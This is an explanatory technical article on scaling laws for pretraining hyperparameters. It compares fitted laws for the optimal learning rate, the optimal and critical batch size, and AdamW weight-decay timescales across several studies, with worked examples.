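The run with the lowest loss is only a rough guide to the best learning rate, because the grid is coarse and the random seed also affects the loss. Most studies therefore fit a smooth curve first. Near the minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in the logarithm of the learning rate,

$$L(\eta) \approx L_{\min} + c\left(\log_2\frac{\eta}{\eta^*}\right)^2,$$

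and the lowest point of the fitted parabola gives $\eta^*$.

### Three fitted laws

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an early law with its model DeepSeek LLM in 2024. Its scaling experiments covered compute budgets from $10^{17}$ to $3\times10^{20}$ operations. Later versions of the survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) give the formula as

$$\eta^* = 0.3118\,C^{-0.125}.$$

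Because this law depends only on compute, doubling the parameters has the same effect as doubling the tokens.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, separated the two effects. They trained 3,700 models, which took nearly one million hours on Nvidia H800 GPUs. Their main sweep covered 60 million to 1 billion parameters and 2 to 100 billion tokens, with AdamW and a cosine schedule. The result, which they call Step Law, is

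$$\eta^* = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307}.$$

OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models, derived its own law in August 2026. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained AdamW models of 47 to 983 million parameters on 6 to 300 billion tokens, with a WSD schedule, and found

$$\eta^* = 0.371\,N^{-0.417}D^{0.0862}.$$

On a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they had left out of the fit, the predicted learning rates were off by 28% on average.

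For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, Step Law gives

$$1.79\times(10^9)^{-0.713}\times(2\times10^{10})^{0.307} \approx 1.0\times10^{-3},$$

and the OpenEuroLLM law gives

$$0.371\times(10^9)^{-0.417}\times(2\times10^{10})^{0.0862} \approx 5.1\times10^{-4}.$$

The table adds a 7-billion-parameter model, about seven times as large as any model in either fit, and DeepSeek's law for comparison.

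| Law | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Step Law | 0.0010 | 0.00045 |
| OpenEuroLLM | 0.00051 | 0.00027 |
| DeepSeek | 0.00096 | 0.00059 |

Step Law's learning rate is twice OpenEuroLLM's for the smaller model and 1.7 times as high for the larger one. The teams' different schedules might explain the gap, though neither team tested this. Over a whole run, Step Law's cosine schedule averages about half its peak learning rate, while OpenEuroLLM's schedule, which decays only over the last 20% of the tokens, averages about 90%. For the smaller model, the average learning rate is then 0.00050 with Step Law and 0.00046 with OpenEuroLLM. Batch size doesn't explain the gap, because both teams' formulas recommend about 450,000 tokens per batch for the smaller model.

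The exponents also differ less than they seem to when data grows in proportion to model size. If $D = 20N$, the exponents on $N$ and $D$ in each law combine into a single exponent on $N$, and the best learning rate falls as $N^{-0.41}$ under Step Law and $N^{-0.33}$ under the OpenEuroLLM law. Porian and colleagues found $N^{-0.36}$ when tuning at this ratio. The laws diverge for small models trained for a long time, which many developers now build. If the 1-billion-parameter model trains on 160 billion tokens instead of 20 billion, Step Law raises the learning rate by 89% and the OpenEuroLLM law raises it by 20%, but DeepSeek's law lowers it by 23%.

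### Why more data can raise or lower the best learning rate

Step Law and the OpenEuroLLM law both imply that longer training calls for a higher learning rate, while most earlier work found the opposite. They differ because both laws assume that the developer also picks the best batch size for each run, and the best batch size grows with the amount of data.

Ajroldi and colleagues separated the effects by fitting the best learning rate at every batch size $M$. Near the middle of their range, the result is approximately

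$$\eta^* \propto N^{-0.54}\,D^{-0.25}\,M^{0.80}.$$

So at a fixed batch size, the best learning rate falls as training gets longer. In the same experiments, the best batch size grew as $N^{0.145}D^{0.46}$. Substituting this for $M$ gives

$$\eta^* \propto N^{-0.54+0.80\times0.145}\,D^{-0.25+0.80\times0.46} = N^{-0.42}\,D^{0.12},$$

which is close to the exponents of −0.417 and 0.086 in the joint law.

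For example, if the amount of data increases tenfold and the batch size stays fixed, the best learning rate falls to 56% of its old value. Moving to the new best batch size, which is 2.9 times as large, multiplies the best learning rate by 2.3, for a net increase of about 30%.

Writing the law in terms of the number of steps $K$ makes it easier to interpret. Since $D = MK$,

$$\eta^* \propto N^{-0.54}\,M^{0.55}\,K^{-0.25}.$$

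A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which permits larger steps, and the best learning rate rises roughly as the square root of the batch size. With more steps, the weights can cover the same distance in smaller moves. Ajroldi and colleagues also find that the best learning rate depends much less on the amount of data when batches are large, and suggest this may be because even a long run then has few steps.

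Using a joint law is a mistake when hardware or another constraint fixes the batch size. For an eightfold longer run at a fixed batch size, the exponent of −0.25 implies a 40% lower learning rate. Step Law would instead raise the rate by 89%, making it about three times too high.

### Longer training at a fixed batch size

Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, studied training length in more than 250 runs, nearly all with half a million tokens per batch. For a 350-million-parameter model, the best learning rate fell from 0.00060 with 50 billion tokens to 0.00024 with 400 billion. For models of at least 760 million parameters, they fitted

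$$\eta^* = 0.00155\,N^{-0.23}D^{-0.32},$$

with $N$ and $D$ in billions. Doubling the length of training therefore lowers the best learning rate by 20%. The law also predicted the best learning rates of a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, which they had excluded from the fit.

For a 50-million-parameter model, Bjorck and colleagues fitted the trend in the best learning rate to runs of 25 to 100 billion tokens and extended it to 800 billion. The predictions were within about 15% of the measured values. The best learning rate for 100 billion tokens would have been more than 250% too high at 800 billion. The best learning rate fell in the same way when they repeated one set of 25 billion tokens up to four times, so the cause is the length of training, not the amount of distinct text. Using μP did not remove the effect.

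Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found nearly the same exponents with mixture-of-experts models and much larger batches.

| Study | Exponent of $N$ | Exponent of $D$ | Model sizes in the fit | Tokens per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjorck and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.32 | 0.76 to 2.7 billion | 0.5 million |
| Zhou and colleagues | −0.22 | −0.35 | 0.55 to 3 billion | 4 million |
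| Ajroldi and colleagues | −0.54 | −0.25 | 0.05 to 0.98 billion | 0.07 to 4 million |

All three studies used AdamW. They agree fairly well on the effect of training length but disagree on the effect of model size, possibly because Ajroldi and colleagues used smaller models. However, small models don't behave consistently across studies. Bjorck and colleagues measured a much steeper exponent for $D$ in their smallest models (−0.70 at 50 million parameters), whereas the fit by Ajroldi and colleagues gets steeper as models grow.

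With extremely large batches, the best learning rate rises as training gets longer, even when the batch size is fixed. In *Time Transfer* (2024), Filatov, Ebert and colleagues trained models of 32 to 354 million parameters on 1 to 275 billion tokens. With batches of 0.26 or 1 million tokens, the best learning rate fell about fourfold as training became 128 times longer. They describe this small-batch trend as an inverse square root, but a fourfold drop implies an exponent of only about −0.3, in line with Bjorck and colleagues. With batches of 17 or 67 million tokens, the best learning rate instead rose by up to a factor of four.

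The proposed explanation is that the best learning rate rises with batch size up to a critical batch size, then falls. The critical batch size grows with training length, so a batch that is far too large for a short run is less excessive in a long one. The reversal has little practical importance for models of this size, because with 67 million tokens per batch, a run of 2 billion tokens has only about 30 steps.

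The learning rate schedule can also affect these results. Zhou and colleagues and *Time Transfer* kept the learning rate constant after warmup to save compute, assuming that the final decay doesn't change which learning rate is best. A check in *Time Transfer* supported this assumption, but Ajroldi and colleagues, using more runs, found that the best learning rate after the decay was up to four times the best one before it. A high learning rate adds noise that raises the loss until the decay removes the noise. Laws fitted to runs without decay may therefore recommend learning rates that are too low.

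### The cost of a wrong learning rate

Bjorck and colleagues published the losses of a 350-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Its best learning rate was about 0.00058. The loss was 2.914 at 0.0006, 2.920 at 0.0003 and 2.940 at 0.00015. A parabola through these points has $c \approx 0.007$ nats, which gives the loss increases in the table below. The last column uses the scaling exponent of 0.05 for compute.

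| Error in the learning rate | Increase in loss | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.4 | 0.002 | 1% |
| Factor of 2 | 0.007 | 5% |
| Factor of 4 | 0.028 | 21% |

On this curve, choosing Step Law over the OpenEuroLLM law changes the result by at most about 5% of compute. That is small compared with the effect of many other pretraining decisions, but not compared with the smaller published gains from new optimizers. A comparison of optimizers can therefore mislead if one optimizer's learning rate is off by a factor of two or more.

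The penalty for missing the best learning rate shrinks in longer runs. *Time Transfer* found that it fell by up to half each time the number of tokens quadrupled. Bjorck and colleagues estimate that Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 at 2.6 times the best learning rate, and that this raised its loss by at most 0.027 nats. They base the loss figure on a run of 100 billion tokens, a tenth of Llama's training length. A learning rate that is too high can also make training diverge, a risk the parabola doesn't capture. Two of Bjorck and colleagues' small models diverged at the highest learning rate they tested.

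Li and colleagues compared complete laws by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with 120 combinations of learning rate and batch size. Step Law's settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the best. The gap was 0.37% for the law by Porian and colleagues, and about 0.93% for the laws by DeepSeek and by Bjorck and colleagues. A 0.93% gap in loss is equivalent to about 20% of compute.

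This test favored Step Law because Li and colleagues used the same schedule for the fit and the test, always decaying the learning rate to 0.00001. Many earlier studies, including that of Bjorck and colleagues, decayed it to a tenth of the peak. A high peak then also means a high final learning rate, which raises the loss, so the best peak appears lower than it would with a full decay. Step Law did transfer well to other data and architectures. Its settings gave losses within 0.25% of the best on three other mixtures of text and code, and within 0.5% on mixture-of-experts models.

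### What is known for Muon

All the laws above describe AdamW. For Muon, the most direct evidence comes from a blog post by Lucas Lingle, who swept learning rate and batch size for models with 46, 109 and 368 million parameters. Lingle used the common scaling that is supposed to let Muon reuse AdamW's learning rate, but the exponents of $N$ and $D$ still differed substantially from AdamW's, and the exponent of $D$ changed sign. Lingle suspects the sign changed because Muon's best batch size grew more slowly with data, as $D^{0.4}$ instead of $D^{0.6}$. This fits the calculation above, in which the best learning rate rises with data only if the batch grows fast.

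The evidence is too weak to predict Muon's best learning rate in a large run. The longest runs used about 1 billion tokens, so the largest model was trained on at most 3 tokens per parameter. The exponent of $N$ was also estimated from only three model sizes, so it depends heavily on each one.

Filatov, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm*, made a larger study of Scion, Muon's close relative, in over two thousand runs. They measured the effect of training length on a 69-million-parameter model and found

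$$\eta^* \propto M^{0.62}\,D^{-0.56}.$$

The best batch size grew as $D^{0.45}$, which adds only $0.62\times0.45 = 0.28$ to the learning rate's exponent for $D$. The best learning rate therefore falls as $D^{-0.28}$ even when the batch size is optimal. Filatov and colleagues call this consistent with Step Law, but Step Law's exponent for $D$ has the opposite sign. They used no momentum, weight decay or learning rate decay in these runs, so their exponents may not hold for Muon as developers normally use it.

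*Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) also reports that the best peak learning rate for a variant of Muon falls as the inverse square root of training length. These results may not mean that orthogonalized updates need a faster reduction than AdamW's exponent of about −0.3. Bjorck and colleagues measured −0.70 for AdamW at 50 million parameters, so the steep exponent for Scion may come from the small model rather than the optimizer.

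Muon may not be very sensitive to the learning rate. Magakyan and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.01 to 0.05 on models with 77 million parameters and saw little difference in the loss. At 160 million parameters, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 worked equally well. They then used 0.01 for all larger models, relying on Muon's width rule instead of tuning again.

### Fitted laws compared with μP

μP and fitted laws can be compared directly by converting width into parameters. Since $N$ grows roughly as $d^3$, μP's rule for AdamW, $\eta \propto 1/d$, is equivalent to $N^{-0.33}$. The exponents measured at a fixed batch size and training length lie on both sides of this value, at about −0.23 and −0.54.

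In compute-optimal training, $D$ grows with $N$. If the batch size stays fixed, the law by Bjorck and colleagues implies that the best learning rate scales as $N^{-0.55}$, so μP alone would set it 1.5 times too high after a sevenfold increase in model size. If the batch size grows optimally, the OpenEuroLLM law implies $N^{-0.33}$, the same as μP. The effects of longer training and larger batches then cancel, which may be one reason μP often works in practice even though it accounts for neither.

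Zhou and colleagues compared their fitted law with μP on mixture-of-experts models trained on 500 billion tokens. The μP setup included added rules for depth, weight decay and training length, and was tuned on a 2-billion-parameter model. The fitted law gave better test scores at both 4 and 12 billion parameters. After a further 100 billion tokens with a decaying learning rate, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted law and 42.2% with μP. On CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

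These results are more likely to come from one of the added rules, the initialization or the tuning itself than from a failure of μP's width rule. The 4-billion-parameter model had twice as many parameters as the tuning model and differed from it only in width, so it was about 1.4 times as wide. Even a wrong width rule would have changed the learning rate too little to matter much.

Zhou and colleagues also found that setting separate learning rates for the embedding, hidden, routing and output layers barely changed the loss, which they attribute to modern architectures. Their models normalize the query and key vectors inside attention. When they removed this step, attention scores grew with width, the instability that μP is meant to prevent.

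Fitted laws cover training length, which μP does not, but their constants depend on the schedule, the data and how each study counts parameters. A developer who borrows a published law could easily get a learning rate that is off by a factor of two. μP requires only a sweep on one small model, which accounts for the developer's own data and schedule. To combine the two methods, Bjorck and colleagues suggest finding the best learning rate in short runs, using μP or a similar method to adjust for width, and then multiplying by $(D_{\text{long}}/D_{\text{short}})^{-0.32}$. For a run 16 times as long with the same batch size, this reduces the learning rate to 41% of the short-run value.

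## Optimal and critical batch size

Developers choose a batch size to minimize loss or to shorten training. The optimal batch size gives the lowest final loss for a fixed number of parameters and tokens. With enough GPUs to process the parts of a batch in parallel, a run with larger batches takes fewer steps and finishes sooner. Beyond the critical batch size, however, larger batches require substantially more tokens to reach the same loss.

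### The trade-off between steps and tokens

McCandlish and colleagues derived this trade-off from gradient noise. At the best learning rate, noise divides the progress of each step by $1 + M_{\text{noise}}/M$. If $K_{\min}$ steps are enough with noiseless gradients, a run with batch size $M$ therefore needs

$$K = K_{\min}\left(1+\frac{M_{\text{noise}}}{M}\right), \qquad D = MK = K_{\min}M_{\text{noise}}\left(1+\frac{M}{M_{\text{noise}}}\right).$$

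The number of tokens can't fall below $D_{\min} = K_{\min}M_{\text{noise}}$. The critical batch size is $M_{\text{crit}} = D_{\min}/K_{\min}$, which in this idealized case equals the noise scale. Combining the two equations gives

$$\left(\frac{K}{K_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{D}{D_{\min}}-1\right) = \frac{M_{\text{crit}}}{M}\cdot\frac{M}{M_{\text{crit}}} = 1.$$

At $M = M_{\text{crit}}$ both brackets equal 1, so the run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens.

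| Batch size relative to $M_{\text{crit}}$ | Steps relative to $K_{\min}$ | Tokens relative to $D_{\min}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

The noise scale changes during a real run, so researchers usually estimate $K_{\min}$ and $D_{\min}$ by training to the same loss at several batch sizes and fitting the relation to the results.

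### Why the smallest batch is not the best

The relation can also be written as $D = D_{\min} + K_{\min}M$. In this form, the number of tokens needed always rises with the batch size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Power Lines* that this implies an optimal batch size of one. That implication is wrong for AdamW, whose optimal batch in a typical run contains hundreds of thousands of tokens.

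One reason is that the derivation lets the learning rate adapt to the noise at every step. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, worked out what happens when the learning rate stays fixed. For plain gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$ and a curvature of 1, the expected drop in loss per step is proportional to

$$1 - \frac{\eta M_{\text{noise}}}{2M}.$$

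The loss falls only if the batch is larger than $\eta M_{\text{noise}}/2$. Since the noise scale rises as the loss falls, a batch that is large enough early in training can later become too small.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters, using AdamW with a constant learning rate and batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. The loss curves crossed, because small batches needed fewer tokens to reach high losses while large batches needed fewer to reach low ones. This doesn't refute the original relation, which assumes a well-chosen learning rate for every batch size. All these runs used a learning rate of 0.0006, and a lower one would have helped the small batches.

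AdamW's second moment is another likely cause, even with a well-tuned learning rate, because small batches need a higher $\beta_2$. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) tuned $\beta_2$ for each batch size. For their 85-million-parameter model, the best value was 0.999 at the four smallest batch sizes and 0.95 at the five largest. Step Law's runs all used 0.95, which probably put small batches at a disadvantage and may have made the optimal batch size look larger than it is.

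### How the critical batch size grows

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4. They defined the critical batch size as the one that takes 20% more tokens than the minimum to reach a target loss. It barely changed when they increased the number of parameters at a fixed 3 billion tokens, but it grew clearly when they trained a 302-million-parameter model for longer. Their fitted law, in tokens, is

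$$M_{20\%} = 22.91\,D^{0.47}.$$

For 100 billion tokens, this gives 3.4 million tokens per batch. Under the McCandlish relation, a 20% overhead occurs at a fifth of $M_{\text{crit}}$, so comparing this value with studies that use the original definition requires multiplying it by five, to 17 million.

Researchers also use the law to set a ceiling on batch size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* subtracts 20% from the law's prediction as a safety margin and rounds down to a power of two. This gives batches of 262,144 tokens for a run of 1 billion tokens and about 2.1 million for a run of 152 billion.

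Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras trained about 400 models with AdamW and studied both the optimal and the critical batch size. To find the critical batch size, they used the relation $D = D_{\min}(1+M/M_{\text{crit}})$. Both batch sizes followed power laws in $D$ and did not depend on $N$. The critical batch size grew roughly as the square root of $D$, and the optimal batch size grew more slowly, as $D^{0.383}$. In longer runs, a developer can therefore go further above the optimal batch size before reaching the critical one.

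The critical batch size also depends on the optimizer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* that it is much larger for Adam than for gradient descent with momentum.

### Adjusting the learning rate to the batch size

Developers who change the batch size often adjust the learning rate by a rule instead of tuning it again. For plain gradient descent, they usually scale the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, so a batch four times as large gets four times the learning rate. For Adam and AdamW, they usually scale it with the square root of the batch size, so the same change doubles the learning rate.

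Both rules aim to make the weights move in the same way over the same tokens. Take a stretch of $T$ tokens during which the true gradient $G$ of one weight hardly changes. The optimizer makes $T/M$ steps, and each batch gradient equals $G$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt M$. Under plain gradient descent, the weight's total movement has

$$\text{mean} = -\frac{\eta}{M}\,TG, \qquad \text{variance} = \left(\frac{\eta}{M}\right)^2 T\sigma^2.$$

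Both depend on the learning rate and batch size only through the ratio $\eta/M$, so the linear rule leaves them unchanged. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) also bases its measure of noise on this ratio.

Adam divides the gradient by $\sqrt v$. When noise dominates, $\sqrt v$ is about $\sigma/\sqrt M$, so a larger batch also makes Adam divide by a smaller number. The movement then has

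$$\text{mean} = -\frac{\eta}{\sqrt M}\,\frac{TG}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{variance} = \left(\frac{\eta}{\sqrt M}\right)^2 T.$$

Keeping $\eta/\sqrt M$ fixed now preserves both, which gives the square-root rule.

Neither rule works for batches so large that noise no longer dominates. For plain gradient descent, the best learning rate levels off. For Adam, Zhou and colleagues cite a formula from 2024:

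$$\eta^* = \frac{2\,\eta_{\max}}{\sqrt{M_{\text{noise}}/M}+\sqrt{M/M_{\text{noise}}}}.$$

The best learning rate grows as $\sqrt M$ for small batch sizes $M$ and peaks when $M$ equals the noise scale. At four times the noise scale, the best learning rate has fallen to 80% of its peak.

Ajroldi and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.80 for AdamW at a fixed number of tokens, which is between the square-root rule's 0.5 and the linear rule's 1. The derivation of the square-root rule assumes that AdamW's running averages always cover the same number of tokens, which would require lowering $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for larger batches. Developers rarely do this, which may explain part of the difference. If the batch quadruples, the measured exponent implies a learning rate 3.0 times as high instead of 2.0, and an error of that size raises the loss only slightly near the optimum.

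### Increasing the batch size during a run

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the critical batch size changes during a training run. They started from checkpoints of OLMo 1B and 7B, open models from the Allen Institute for AI. From each checkpoint, they trained several branches for 2 billion tokens, each with the batch size multiplied by a different factor $k$ and the learning rate by $\sqrt k$. They took the critical batch size to be the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 nats of the losses with smaller batches.

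The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 sequences, or 17 million tokens. The curves for the two model sizes were similar, in line with the finding that model size hardly affects it. But the tolerance of 0.01 nats is loose enough that the test could miss a considerable waste of tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla law, lowering the loss by that much after 500 billion tokens takes about 30% more data.

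The noise scale was a poor substitute for these measurements. Developers usually compute it as $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/|G|^2$, which leaves out the curvature, and the theory behind it assumes plain gradient descent. Merrill and colleagues found that this estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude for both models. For the 7B model, it also did not rise and level off as the critical batch size did.

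Because the critical batch size grows during training, they proposed batch size warmup, which means starting with small batches and doubling their size whenever the critical batch size doubles. They trained OLMo 1B on 608 billion tokens, starting with 1,024 sequences per batch. They doubled the batch size at 168 and 503 billion tokens, multiplying the learning rate by $\sqrt2$ each time. They then trained it on a further 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. Two control runs kept the batch size fixed.

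| Batch size in sequences | Loss before the final decay | Loss after the final decay | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | none |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 43% |
| 4,096 throughout | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 75% |

Batch size warmup cut the number of steps from about 157,000 to 89,000 without raising the loss. Its loss advantage over small batches shrank from 0.017 to 0.005 nats during the final decay, probably because the decay removed noise that the larger batches had already reduced. Losses on two held-out text collections were mixed, and the small-batch run did best on the correct answers to test questions.

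The results are weaker evidence that the warmup itself is necessary. The run with large batches throughout ended with a loss only 0.002 nats higher than the small-batch run, and it saved far more steps. Merrill and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so that difference could come from random variation, and it's hard to tell how much of the warmup's advantage is real.

Zhou and colleagues also increased the batch size during training, from 2 to 6 million tokens in four stages of 125 billion tokens. This gave lower losses and better test scores than a fixed batch of 4 million tokens, for both a standard and a mixture-of-experts model. Most of these runs kept the learning rate constant, so the larger batches partly replaced learning rate decay. Raising the learning rate by the square-root rule at each stage did not improve results further, because a higher learning rate restores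 the noise that a larger batch removes. With a weight decay of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the benefit of increasing the batch size nearly vanished by the end of training.

### A scaling law that includes batch size

Schaipp included batch size in the Chinchilla law by splitting its data term into a term for batch size and a term for steps:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{M^\beta} + \frac{C}{K^\gamma}.$$

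Here $B$ and $C$ are fitted constants, and $C$ is not compute. The form resembles theoretical loss bounds for optimizers related to Scion, in which the penalties shrink as $1/\sqrt M$ and $1/\sqrt K$.

For a fixed number of tokens, $K = D/M$, and the law becomes

$$L(M) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + B M^{-\beta} + C D^{-\gamma} M^{\gamma}.$$

The third term falls as the batch grows and the fourth rises, so there is an optimum between very small and very large batches. Setting the derivative with respect to $M$ to zero gives

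$$\beta B M^{-\beta} = \gamma C D^{-\gamma} M^{\gamma}, \qquad M^* = \left(\frac{\beta B\,D^{\gamma}}{\gamma C}\right)^{1/(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

The optimal batch size therefore grows as $D^{\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)}$ and does not depend on $N$. With the optimal batch size, both penalties shrink at the same rate, and the Chinchilla law returns:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{\hat B}{D^\tau}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\beta\gamma}{\beta+\gamma},$$

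where $\hat B$ combines the constants of the two terms.

Schaipp fitted the law to the runs that Li and colleagues had published with Step Law. The exponents are $\beta = 0.139$ and $\gamma = 0.182$, which give

$$M^* = 0.667\,D^{0.566}.$$

Step Law's own formula is $M^* = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$, and at 100 billion tokens the two differ by only about 1%.

The three-term law's main advantage is that it needs fewer runs. Li and colleagues kept only the batch size with the lowest loss at each pair of $N$ and $D$, which requires testing 5 to 10 batch sizes per pair. The three-term law also uses the losses from the worse batch sizes. Fitted to two randomly chosen batch sizes per pair, or 68 of the 246 results (28%), it still gave $M^* = 0.84\,D^{0.555}$. Fitting the best batch sizes directly to the same 68 results gave an exponent of 0.21, which is useless for extrapolation. However, each result is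 the best of several learning rates, so the total number of training runs is still large.

The formula gives model size a separate term, so it assumes that the optimal batch size is independent of $N$ and can't be used to test this. When Schaipp fitted each model size separately, the constants implied that $M^*$ grows as about $D^{0.77}$ for the two smallest models and $D^{0.47}$ for the three largest. The smallest models had only 13 results each, so this trend may be unreliable. But Ajroldi and colleagues also found that the optimal batch size grows with $N$, both at a fixed learning rate and when they chose the best learning rate for each run. In the second case, their exponents imply that ten times as many parameters raise the optimal batch size by a factor of only 1.4.

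The three-term law is unsuitable for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. On Li and colleagues' runs, the fitted $E$ is practically zero and the exponent $\tau$ is 0.079, whereas an ordinary Chinchilla fit to the best runs gives an $E$ of 1.26 and a data exponent of 0.336. A mild penalty that keeps $E$ away from zero raises it to 0.73 but hardly changes the predicted batch sizes, which suggests that they don't depend much on the near-zero $E$.

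### Why predictions of the optimal batch size differ

Three published laws for AdamW give the following optimal batch sizes, in millions of tokens. *Power Lines* measures batch size in sequences, converted here assuming 2,048 tokens per sequence.

| Law | Formula in tokens | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step Law | $0.58\,D^{0.571}$ | 0.30 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
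| DeepSeek | $0.086\,D^{0.688}$ | 0.65 | 3.2 | 15.5 |
| *Power Lines* | $62.7\,D^{0.383}$ | 0.42 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

At 100 billion training tokens, Step Law and *Power Lines* give nearly the same batch size. The formula by Ajroldi and colleagues gives a similar value, about 0.9 million tokens, for a 1-billion-parameter model.

DeepSeek's prediction is about three times as high, partly because of how Schaipp converted it. The original formula, $0.2920\,C^{0.3271}$, depends on compute, and converting it to depend on $D$ assumes that the model has the compute-optimal size, about 5 billion parameters at 100 billion tokens. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same tokens, the original formula gives 1.8 million tokens per batch.

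The conversion also affects the exponent. In compute-optimal training, $N$ and $D$ grow together, so any effect of model size adds to the apparent effect of data. The exponents from Ajroldi and colleagues imply that the optimal batch size would grow as $D^{0.61}$ under this allocation, compared with $D^{0.46}$ at a fixed model size. The added effect of model size accounts for part of DeepSeek's exponent of 0.688. Li and colleagues make the related criticism that fixing the compute budget restricted the combinations of $N$ and $D$ that DeepSeek could sample.

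When developers reuse these laws, it matters whether batch size is measured in sequences or tokens. The *Power Lines* formula uses sequences, so it recommends twice as many tokens per batch when sequences are 4,096 tokens long instead of 2,048. Schaipp found similar optimal batch sizes in tokens for the runs by Li and colleagues, which used 2,048 tokens per sequence, and those from OpenEuroLLM, which used 4,096. This suggests that tokens are the better unit.

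The exponents are also hard to measure because the loss is flat near the optimum. Schaipp estimates that the batch sizes that waste at most 5% of compute span about a factor of four, so random variation can easily move the apparent optimum to a neighboring batch size. A direct fit to Li and colleagues' data gave nearly Step Law's formula, but when Schaipp left out the longest run at each model size, the fit changed to $6.29\,D^{0.468}$. The new fit lowers the predicted batch size only to 0.9 million at 100 billion tokens, but halves it at 10 trillion, from about 15 million to 8 million.

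For runs of around 100 billion tokens, the choice between Step Law and *Power Lines* therefore hardly matters. DeepSeek's predicted batch size of 3.2 million tokens probably wastes more than 5% of compute if the true optimum is near 1.1 million, but it cuts the number of steps by almost two thirds, which a developer with many GPUs might prefer. At 10 trillion tokens, the predictions range from 6 million for *Power Lines* to 76 million for DeepSeek, so choosing a batch size would require further tests.

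## Weight decay and limits on the size of weights

The best weight decay also depends on batch size and training length. Weight decay in AdamW gradually shrinks the contribution of old updates, so it determines how much of the training data still affects the final weights.

### Weights as a moving average of updates

Let $u_t$ be the update that AdamW computes at step $t$, before it multiplies by the learning rate. The step is then

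$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta u_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{u_t}{\lambda}\right).$$

This has the same form as the running averages inside AdamW, so the weights are a moving average of past updates, scaled by $-1/\lambda$, as Wang and Aitchison (2024) pointed out in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*. After $s$ steps, an update's contribution has shrunk by a factor of $(1-\eta\lambda)^s \approx e^{-\eta\lambda s}$, so the average covers about the last $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. The contribution of the initial weights shrinks at the same rate.

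Dividing the memory by the number of steps, $K = D/M$, gives the timescale $\tau$, the fraction of the training data that the memory covers:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda K} = \frac{M}{\eta\lambda D}.$$

Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model trains on 20 billion tokens with 0.5 million tokens per batch, a peak learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. At the peak learning rate, the memory is 10,000 steps, or 25% of the 40,000-step run. Doubling the batch size cuts the run to 20,000 steps, so the same memory covers half the data. Returning to 25% requires a weight decay of 0.2, or 0.14 if the learning rate also rises by a factor of $\sqrt2$. If the training data instead grows eightfold at the original batch size, 10,000 steps cover only 3% of it, and returning to 25% requires a weight decay of 0.0125.

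Wang and Aitchison proposed keeping the timescale constant. They trained image classifiers on 80,000 to 1.28 million images for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and a 124-million-parameter language model on parts of a web dataset for about four epochs. The best $\lambda$ was much lower for larger datasets, but the best timescale, measured in epochs, hardly changed.

### The best timescale for language models

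Language models usually see each token only about once. Bergsma and colleagues studied this case in *Power Lines*, with 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. For a 610-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter, the best timescale was the same for batches of 63 to 2,016 sequences, so the best $\lambda$ rose in proportion to the batch size. But the best timescale fell as the number of tokens per parameter rose:

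$$\tau^* \approx \left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{-0.5}.$$

The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.975, and refitting it to random subsets of the data gave exponents mostly between −0.53 and −0.51. According to this law, the memory should cover about 22% of the data at 20 tokens per parameter and 8% at 160. In the example above, eight times as much data then requires a $\lambda$ of about 0.035 instead of 0.0125. The law also held for larger runs that Bergsma and colleagues left out of the fit, including a 3.3-billion-parameter model that took about 1,000 times as much compute as their smallest.

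Substituting the law into the definition of $\tau$ gives

$$\eta\lambda \approx \frac{M}{\sqrt{ND}}.$$

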